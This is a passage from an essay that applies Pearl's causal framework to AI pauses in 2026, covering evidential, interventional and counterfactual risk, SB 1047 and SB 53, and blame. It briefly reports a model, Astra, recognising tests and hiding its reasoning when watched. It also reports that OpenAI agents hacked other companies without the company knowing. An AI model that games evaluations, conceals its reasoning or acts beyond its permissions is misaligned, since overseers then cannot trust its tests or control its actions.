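**Hardware overhang** is the main technical argument against a pause. Chips pile up during the halt, so the first training run afterwards may bring a sudden jump in ability, without the intermediate models that could have warned researchers. This is a reason to expect a higher risk with a pause, but the size of the increase matters. If the jump adds ten points after an alarm, a pause still lowers the risk there from 50% to 40%. If it adds five points in worlds without an alarm, a pause raises the risk there to 8%, as in the second table. The argument therefore counts most strongly against early pauses and against those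 that leave the chips available. Larsen and Dean's cap has this weakness, because companies could return the chips to capabilities research when the cap ended.

The main political argument against a pause is that less careful rivals might not join it. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by a single developer would change who leads the field without creating the broader deliberation it wanted, as Quartz (2026) reports. It said that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. According to Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, Amodei has called the possibility that China and other adversaries might not slow down the "toughest dilemma" of his proposal.

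The size of the effect depends on how likely a rival is to take the lead and how much worse that would be. Suppose that after an alarm, carrying on has a 50% risk, while pausing has a 30% risk if rivals stay behind and a 70% risk if a less careful one takes the lead. Pausing is then safer as long as the chance that a rival takes the lead is below one half. A public alarm would probably frighten rivals too, so that chance should be lower after an alarm than without one, which is another reason to prefer the alarm rule to pausing everywhere.

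Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues in effect that China is unlikely to overtake the United States. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so it can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. He regards this as its real advantage, more than a few months' lead in research, and thinks pacing may slow it little or not at all overall. He considers three ways this could fail: China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot, export controls on chips might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Even if he is right about how likely China is to overtake, a forecaster still has to judge whether Chinese developers would be less careful.

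Donald Trump's objection to slowing down is partly about who leads in AI. "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters in September. Losing the lead to China could be a serious loss for the United States even if it had no effect on the risk of catastrophe. In that case, it belongs among the downsides of a pause, and adding it to the risk as well would count it twice.

**False confidence** is a problem for the alarm rule, because a dangerous model that behaves well because it recognises the test won't trigger the alarm. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe.

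Pearl's formula for a rule assumes that adopting the rule does not change how common the evidence is. This assumption may also fail, because a company that knows a failed test will stop its work has a reason to hide the result or skip the test. Suppose that a third of the alarms never happen as a result, though the worlds without them are just as dangerous. Under the alarm rule, there are then 1,450 catastrophes instead of 1,250, a risk of 14.5%. Always pausing still gives 11.1%, so its advantage over the rule grows from 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

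Better tests would help as much as more pauses. In the original example, 700 of the 3,700 dangerous worlds have no alarm. If outside inspectors raised an alarm in those too, the rule would cut the risk to 11.1%, the same as always pausing, but would pause in only 37% of worlds. No inspectors will find everything, but Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, could be valuable for detecting more of the dangers even if no company ever slowed down voluntarily.

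### Objections that leave the effect of a pause unchanged

Many criticisms in the 2026 exchange do not address what a pause would do. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints about the employees' statement. Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, and accused the signatories of virtue signalling and naivety about China. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The point about China does bear directly on the risk under a pause. Anthropic's argument about a single developer is one answer to the last complaint, but it does not explain why several companies have not agreed to halt together.

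The accusation of virtue signalling is about companies' motives, as is Thompson's (2026) argument in *Frontier Overhangs* that the companies may be sincere but would also find a slower pace strategically useful. If they are right, a company's call for a pause is weaker evidence of danger. Suppose companies halted for commercial reasons in many worlds without an alarm, so that 40% of those worlds had a pause instead of 10%. The observed risk given a pause would fall from 22.4% to 13.6%, even though each pause would have the same effect as before.

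Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to go public. Who supervises a pause affects the interventional figure, because a pause that companies supervise is a different policy from one that a regulator supervises, so Karpf's objection is a reason to compare the two.

Others doubt that a slowdown will happen. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make one unlikely. John Strand, who owns a security firm, makes a similar point about the United States and China in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Their doubts are about how likely a pause is, which affects what a campaign for one can achieve. Someone may reasonably give a pause a 1% chance and still think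 it would halve the risk.

### Two common errors

One error is to conclude that pausing is dangerous because the worlds in which pauses happen are dangerous. A critic who argued against pausing because serious incidents cluster around the halts of 2026 would make this error, as would someone who read the 22.4% and 12.2% as causal effects.

The opposite error is to conclude that pausing works because pauses are more common in the worlds that survive. This is an easy mistake to make when imagining how humanity might survive, since the most convincing stories often include a treaty. In the earlier example with cooperation between the great powers, 15.3% of the worlds that survive had a pause, compared with 7.6% of those that end in catastrophe. But the pause in that example has no effect on the risk, and the surviving worlds are safe because of cooperation.

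An even simpler version needs no confounder. Suppose 100 of 1,000 worlds survive, and 90 of those had a pause. If 810 of the other 900 worlds also had one, the chance of survival is 10% both with a pause (90 of 900) and without (10 of 100), so the high share of pauses among surviving worlds doesn't support pausing.

### Who should use the evidential figure

Someone who learns of a pause but had no part in deciding on it should use the evidential figure. For example, an insurer might have promised to pay $1 million after a large AI accident (one well short of extinction, so that it can still pay). With the probabilities of the alarm example, its expected loss is $147,600. If it learns only that governments have paused, it should raise that estimate to $224,400 and set aside more money. The higher figure already accounts for any accidents the pause prevents, so the insurer should not lower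 its estimate for that reason.

The insurer needs both kinds of figure if it offers a discount to companies that agree to halt risky training. The companies that accept may be unusually careful, or may know that their systems are unusually dangerous. The insurer should base the price on the risk among companies that accept and halt, whatever the reason for that risk. It also has to estimate how the halt changes the risk at those same companies to judge whether requiring a halt prevents accidents.

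Investors are usually bystanders too. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, written after Amodei's essay, Invesco thought a slowdown would threaten a main source of demand for computing power, but it questioned how serious the companies were and expected the story to be short-lived. Invesco had no control over whether the companies slowed down, so it was right to ask what their announcements revealed.

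A government may need both readings in the same decision. Suppose it learns that other countries have halted development, and it can add safety audits that would cut the remaining risk by a quarter. News of the halt raises its risk estimate from 14.8% to 22.4%, so the audits would cut risk by 5.6 percentage points instead of 3.7. The government should update on the foreign halt as an observer would, and then assess its own audits as an intervention.

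## Judging a past decision to pause or not to pause

When a pause ends without a catastrophe, people will want to know whether the pause prevented one. This calls for the counterfactual reading, which is the probability that things would have gone differently under another choice, given what did happen. Here, that means given a single world in which there was an alarm, a pause and no catastrophe. The two earlier readings don't answer the question, because the evidential 22.4% is the risk across all the worlds that pause and the interventional 11.1% is the risk if every world paused.

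After an alarm, the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 50%, but the chance that the pause prevented a catastrophe may be lower. No catastrophe followed the pause, which may be a sign that none would have happened without it.

### Pearl's three steps

Balke and Pearl answer such questions in three steps, which they illustrate with a firing squad. Bob is one of several riflemen, each of whom fires at a prisoner if and only if the captain signals. Bob fired and the prisoner died. Would the prisoner have lived if Bob had not fired?

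- Update on the facts. Bob fired, so the captain must have given the signal.
- Change the decision. Remove the rule that Bob follows the signal, and suppose that he does not fire. The signal stays as it was.
- Predict. The other riflemen still shoot, so the prisoner still dies.

The do-operator already performs the last two steps. The answer is counterfactual because the update uses what happened to work out the background conditions.

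To take these steps for a pause, a forecaster needs to know not only the 30% and 50% but also what share of worlds would end in catastrophe under both choices, under only one, or under neither. The table divides the worlds with an alarm into four kinds and gives two possible sets of shares.

| Kind of world | With a pause | Without a pause | Share if a pause never harms | Share if a pause harms as often as possible |
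|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 30% | 0% |
| Saved by a pause | Safe | Catastrophe | 20% | 50% |
| Harmed by a pause | Catastrophe | Safe | 0% | 30% |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | 50% | 20% |

Both sets of shares give the alarm example's risks of 30% with a pause and 50% without.

Suppose there was an alarm and a pause but no catastrophe. This rules out the doomed worlds and the worlds that a pause harms, leaving 70% of worlds. If the pause were removed and everything else, including the alarm, kept the same, catastrophe would occur only in the worlds that the pause saved. If a pause never harms, those worlds make up 20 of the remaining 70 percentage points, or 29%. If it harms as often as possible, they make up 50 of the 70, or 71%.

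### Necessity and prevention

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without some event, given that both happened. If a government did not pause and a catastrophe followed, this is the chance that a pause would have averted it. In the alarm example, this probability is between 40% (20 of the 50) and 100%.

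The probability of prevention is the chance that a pause prevented a catastrophe, given that there was a pause and no catastrophe. Tian and Pearl call it the probability of sufficiency because it is the chance that not pausing would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

If r₁ is the risk with a pause and r₀ the higher risk without one, the limits are

(r₀ − r₁) / r₀ ≤ necessity ≤ min(r₀, 1 − r₁) / r₀

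(r₀ − r₁) / (1 − r₁) ≤ prevention ≤ min(r₀, 1 − r₁) / (1 − r₁)

These formulas assume that nothing confounds the pause with the outcome, which is true in the alarm example once we know that there was an alarm. Tian and Pearl found that the limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without further information or assumptions. The same reasoning covers pauses that do harm:

| What happened after the alarm | Question | Range |
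|---|---|---|
| Pause, no catastrophe | Did the pause prevent one? | 29%–71% |
| No pause, catastrophe | Would a pause have averted it? | 40%–100% |
| Pause, catastrophe | Did the pause cause it? | 0%–100% |
| No pause, no catastrophe | Would a pause have caused one? | 0%–60% |

The lowest value in every row holds if a pause never causes a catastrophe. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity. Under it, the 20-point gap between 50% and 30% consists entirely of worlds that a pause saves. If a pause causes a catastrophe in some worlds, it has to save equally many extra ones for the gap to stay at 20 points. So a critic who accepts the 30% and 50% but thinks pauses often backfire has to conclude that a pause that ended well is more likely to have prevented a catastrophe.

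Better interventional figures would not narrow these ranges. If a lottery imposed a pause on thousands of worlds and forbade it in thousands of others, the measured risks would be 30% with a pause and 50% without one, whichever set of shares was true, because we could observe each world's outcome under only one of the two conditions.

### What can narrow the range

Observed figures sometimes help in judging a past decision when they differ from the interventional ones. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned to take the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned not to take it. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who did not.

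Together, the trial and the figures for the 2,000 patients outside it show a 100% chance that the drug killed a user who died, although the trial alone might suggest 12.5%, since 2 of the 16 deaths are extra. The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Since 28 patients who avoided the drug did die, none of those who chose it would have died without it, so the drug killed both users who died. This cannot happen after an alarm in the alarm example, where the observed and imposed risks agree.

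Measured characteristics of the case can also narrow the limits, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of “Probabilities of Causation”*. In the version of the example with two grades of alarm, a pause cuts the risk from 70% to 42% after a severe alarm and from 30% to 18% after a mild one. If there was a pause and no catastrophe, the chance that the pause prevented one is at least 48% if the alarm was severe, and between 15% and 37% if it was mild.

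An investigator can also narrow the range by using knowledge of how a pause works. In the earlier safeguards example, a pause raises the chance that safeguards are ready from 20% to 60% and has no other effect. After an alarm, the risk is 10% if safeguards are ready and 60% if they are not. Suppose a pause never delays safeguards and nothing else connects their readiness with the risk. Then the pause can matter only in the 40% of worlds where safeguards are ready because of it, and the range for the probability of prevention shrinks from 29%–71% to 29%–34%.

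Checking whether the safeguards were ready narrows the range further. If they were not, the pause prevented nothing, because they would not have been ready without it either. If they were, the chance that the pause prevented a catastrophe is between 37% and 44%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this approach for investigators who know only part of the causal diagram.

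### Credit when nothing happens

After a successful pause, a world that the pause saved looks the same as one that was never in danger. This problem is greatest for a government that acts early. If it pauses without an alarm and no catastrophe follows, the chance that the pause prevented one is only 2% to 5%, even though the pause cut the risk by the same two fifths as it would have after an alarm. If it does not pause and a catastrophe follows, the chance that a pause would have averted it is at least 40%, with or without an alarm. A government can therefore get much more blame for not pausing than credit for pausing early.

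Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI safety law SB 53, faced this problem in February 2026, when he said that it was too soon to judge the law after one month (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). That is fair, but more time may not help much if most years would be free of catastrophe without the law too. Wiener also took opposition from companies such as OpenAI as a sign that the law was "actually doing something". It may be, but companies have reason to oppose a burdensome law whether or not it makes anyone safer.

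Evidence that a pause removed a danger supports the view that it averted harm better than a quiet month afterwards does. During OpenAI's September halt, tests found unknown flaws in its defences, which it then fixed. This supports the view that the halt averted harm but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI might have run the same tests without halting, and an agent might never have used the flaws.

### Dawid's objection

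The statistician Philip Dawid argued in "Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals" (2000) that statisticians should not rely on quantities that no experiment could check. The share of worlds that a pause saves is one such quantity. He also objected to the assumption, which he called fatalism, that the outcome under each choice is settled in advance. The drug's manufacturer in Tian and Pearl's lawsuit similarly argues that speculation about whether patients would have lived is "purely metaphysical".

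Dawid's objection is strong against a single number, such as a 29% chance that the pause prevented a catastrophe. That number depends on monotonicity, which is only partly testable. Like the earlier bounds, monotonicity requires the overall risk to lie between the two imposed risks. The alarm example passes this test, with 14.8% between 11.1% and 18.5%. But the earlier variant also passes, with 15.1% between 14.6% and 18.5%, even though it violates monotonicity because a pause raises the risk where there is no alarm. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that monotonicity holds.

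The objection is weaker against the ranges, because they do not assume monotonicity. But they do assume that each world has a settled outcome under each choice. If catastrophe is pure chance until it happens, there may be no fact about what would have followed without the pause. The most anyone could say after a pause is that not pausing would have had a 50% chance of catastrophe, or, after a catastrophe without a pause, that a pause would have had a 70% chance of avoiding one. Both figures lie inside the ranges.

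### Backtracking

Suppose there was no alarm, no pause and no catastrophe, and a commentator says, "If the government had paused, we would have been in serious trouble." He might mean that a pause would have done harm. Or he might be reasoning that the government would hardly have paused without an alarm, so if it had paused, there would have been an alarm.

Philosophers call this backtracking, because the commentator reasons from the changed decision back to its causes. He is then using the evidential reading again, and since 72% of the worlds with a pause had an alarm, he gets a risk of 22.4%. With the absence of an alarm held fixed, as Pearl's method requires, the risk if the government had paused is at most 3.2%.

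In the firing squad example, backtracking would mean arguing that if Bob had not fired, the captain would not have given the signal, and the prisoner would have lived. Balke and Pearl designed their method to prevent this. They accept such reasoning about a world that runs as usual. But they take "if Bob had not fired" to mean that something unexpected happened, such as Bob deciding not to fire, and they think people imagine the same kind of thing when they consider a decision.

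David Lewis discussed a similar puzzle in 1979. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thought that some contexts call for the second reading, but that people normally hold the past fixed. On his account, they imagine a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature just before the event, and assume that the laws hold from then on.

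A miracle of this kind resembles the deletion of an arrow, and some logicians equate the two. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no interventions and describes a situation by its facts and causal rules. One alternative is closer to the actual situation than another if it keeps every rule the other keeps, changes no fact the other leaves unchanged, and either keeps more rules or changes fewer facts. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the rules. The paper proves that a standard definition of an actual cause, which Joseph Halpern stated in terms of interventions, has an equivalent in its logic.

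Suppose a government's rule is to pause if and only if there is an alarm, and in a given year there is neither. The two closest ways for it to have paused are that the rule holds and there was an alarm, or that the rule fails and there was none. The first keeps more of the rules and the second keeps more of the facts, so neither is closer. In this logic, it is therefore false that if the government had paused, there would have been an alarm, though it is true that there might have been. It is also true that if the government had paused and kept to its rule, there would have been an alarm, so someone who wants to make the backtracking claim can add "and kept to its rule". The logic contains no probabilities, so it gives no risk figure, but it shows what a commentator has to specify before anyone can calculate one.

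Backtracking is a reasonable way to explain why a government did not pause, since it identifies what would have had to be different for it to pause, but it does not help us judge whether a pause would have been a good idea.

### Claims about 2023, SB 1047 and the events of 2026

AI developers did not heed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. Amodei later argued that a pause then would have achieved little because the models were too primitive to learn much from. This is a non-backtracking counterfactual, since it keeps the facts of 2023 fixed and changes only the decision. But no AI catastrophe has happened, so a 2023 pause could not yet have averted one. His claim is therefore about how much the pause would have lowered the remaining risk, and the interventional probability as of 2023 is enough to assess that. He also mainly considers what alignment researchers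 would have gained, so he could be right about them even if governments would have made good use of the six months.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, called the OpenAI agent that hacked other companies a "canary in the coal mine", according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. This is an evidential claim, because a dying canary, like the low barometer, indicates danger without causing it. The hack is a reason to worry about future systems, but it is not evidence that a pause in 2023 would have made them safer.

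SB 1047, Wiener's first safety bill, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and to build a "kill switch" for emergencies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and Wiener said that day that "we are all less safe as a result" (The San Francisco Standard, *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). This is an interventional claim because it is about how the veto changed the risk. Wiener made it before anything had happened that the bill might have prevented.

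In his veto message, Newsom also made an interventional claim, that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SC Media's *Cybersecurity experts praise veto of California's AI safety bill* quotes the message. If he was right, a safety law can cause harm, and monotonicity fails. Anyone who accepts his argument has to use the whole range, not just the lowest value, when judging what such a law prevented.

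Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 in 2025. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks the original bill should have stood. A stronger law would plausibly have covered the attack, but whether it would have prevented the attack is a question of necessity, which depends on the facts of the case.

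One of those facts is that the company did not know what its models were doing at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). A kill switch could not have stopped the attack while nobody knew about it. Outside auditors might have noticed beforehand that the test environment was insecure, so whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack depends mostly on what its auditors would have inspected.

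Congressman Ted Lieu made a stronger claim in September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown. He called the situation "a direct result" of the Trump administration "letting the AI industry run wild", the Los Angeles Times reports. This claim of necessity implies that federal regulation would have prevented the situation. It is compatible with the claim that SB 1047 would have been enough, because if either law would have prevented the attack, the attack required the absence of both. Lieu gave no reason to think that the probability of necessity is near 100%, and evidence that regulation lowers the risk would set only a minimum for that probability.

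*Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Amodei said a more capable swarm of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. This near-miss claim is also counterfactual, but it changes the agents' abilities and holds policy fixed. It supports the view that the July attack was a serious warning, but it does not show that the halts after the attack prevented anything.

### What blame requires, and what the next decision requires

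Someone who blames a government for a catastrophe usually claims both that it should have acted differently, given what it knew, and that doing so would have averted the harm. The first claim depends on the interventional probabilities at the time. A government that ignores an alarm accepts a 50% risk of catastrophe when pausing would have lowered it to 30%. Unless a pause had large drawbacks, that is a bad decision even if no catastrophe follows. If the government pauses and a catastrophe happens anyway, its decision was still reasonable.

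In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on outside evaluators and a kill switch, in response to the hacks and to growing public alarm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). His change of mind does not by itself show that his veto was a mistake. In the alarm example, a pause lowers the risk by 20 points after an alarm and by 2 points without one, so a governor could consistently refuse a pause in 2024 and want one in 2026. A critic of the veto has to argue that the danger was already clear in 2024, or that the state needed the rules in place before an alarm came. Newsom himself wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe.

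To claim that a different decision would have averted the harm, we need the counterfactual reading. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held an exposure responsible for a harm if it more than doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above 50%. Not pausing after an alarm raises the risk from 30% to 50%, a factor of about 1.7, so it would fail this test. That does not clear the government, because the probability that a pause would have averted the catastrophe could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Not pausing would meet the test if a pause would have cut the risk below 25%.

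A government deciding what to do after the next alarm only needs to compare the risk with a pause, 30%, to the risk without one, 50%. Those figures are the same whether pauses never do harm or often do, so the government does not have to settle which is true. What happened last time should change the figures only slightly, because a single outcome is weak evidence about a risk.

The counterfactual reading can matter for a decision when the same situation continues. Tian and Pearl describe a Mr. B, who has survived his illness without the drug and wonders whether to start taking it. The death rate was 0.2% among users and 1.6% in the trial, but neither is his risk, because he is one of the patients who avoided the drug and survived. His risk is between 0.2% and 3.1%. A government that has come through an alarm without pausing, and is considering a pause over the same systems, is in a similar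 position. Tian and Pearl's method requires that whatever determines the response stays constant between the observation and the decision. They think this is less plausible in economics than in medicine, and it is probably even less plausible for AI, because developers keep replacing the systems.

The counterfactual reading also affects how much a government would gain by investigating past pauses. If pauses never do harm, 30% of worlds with an alarm end in catastrophe whether or not the government pauses, so even a government that knew which kind of world it was in could not get the risk below 30%. If pauses do harm as often as the probabilities allow, such a government could avoid every catastrophe by pausing only in the worlds where a pause helps. Finding out why past pauses worked or failed is therefore much more valuable if pauses sometimes do harm.
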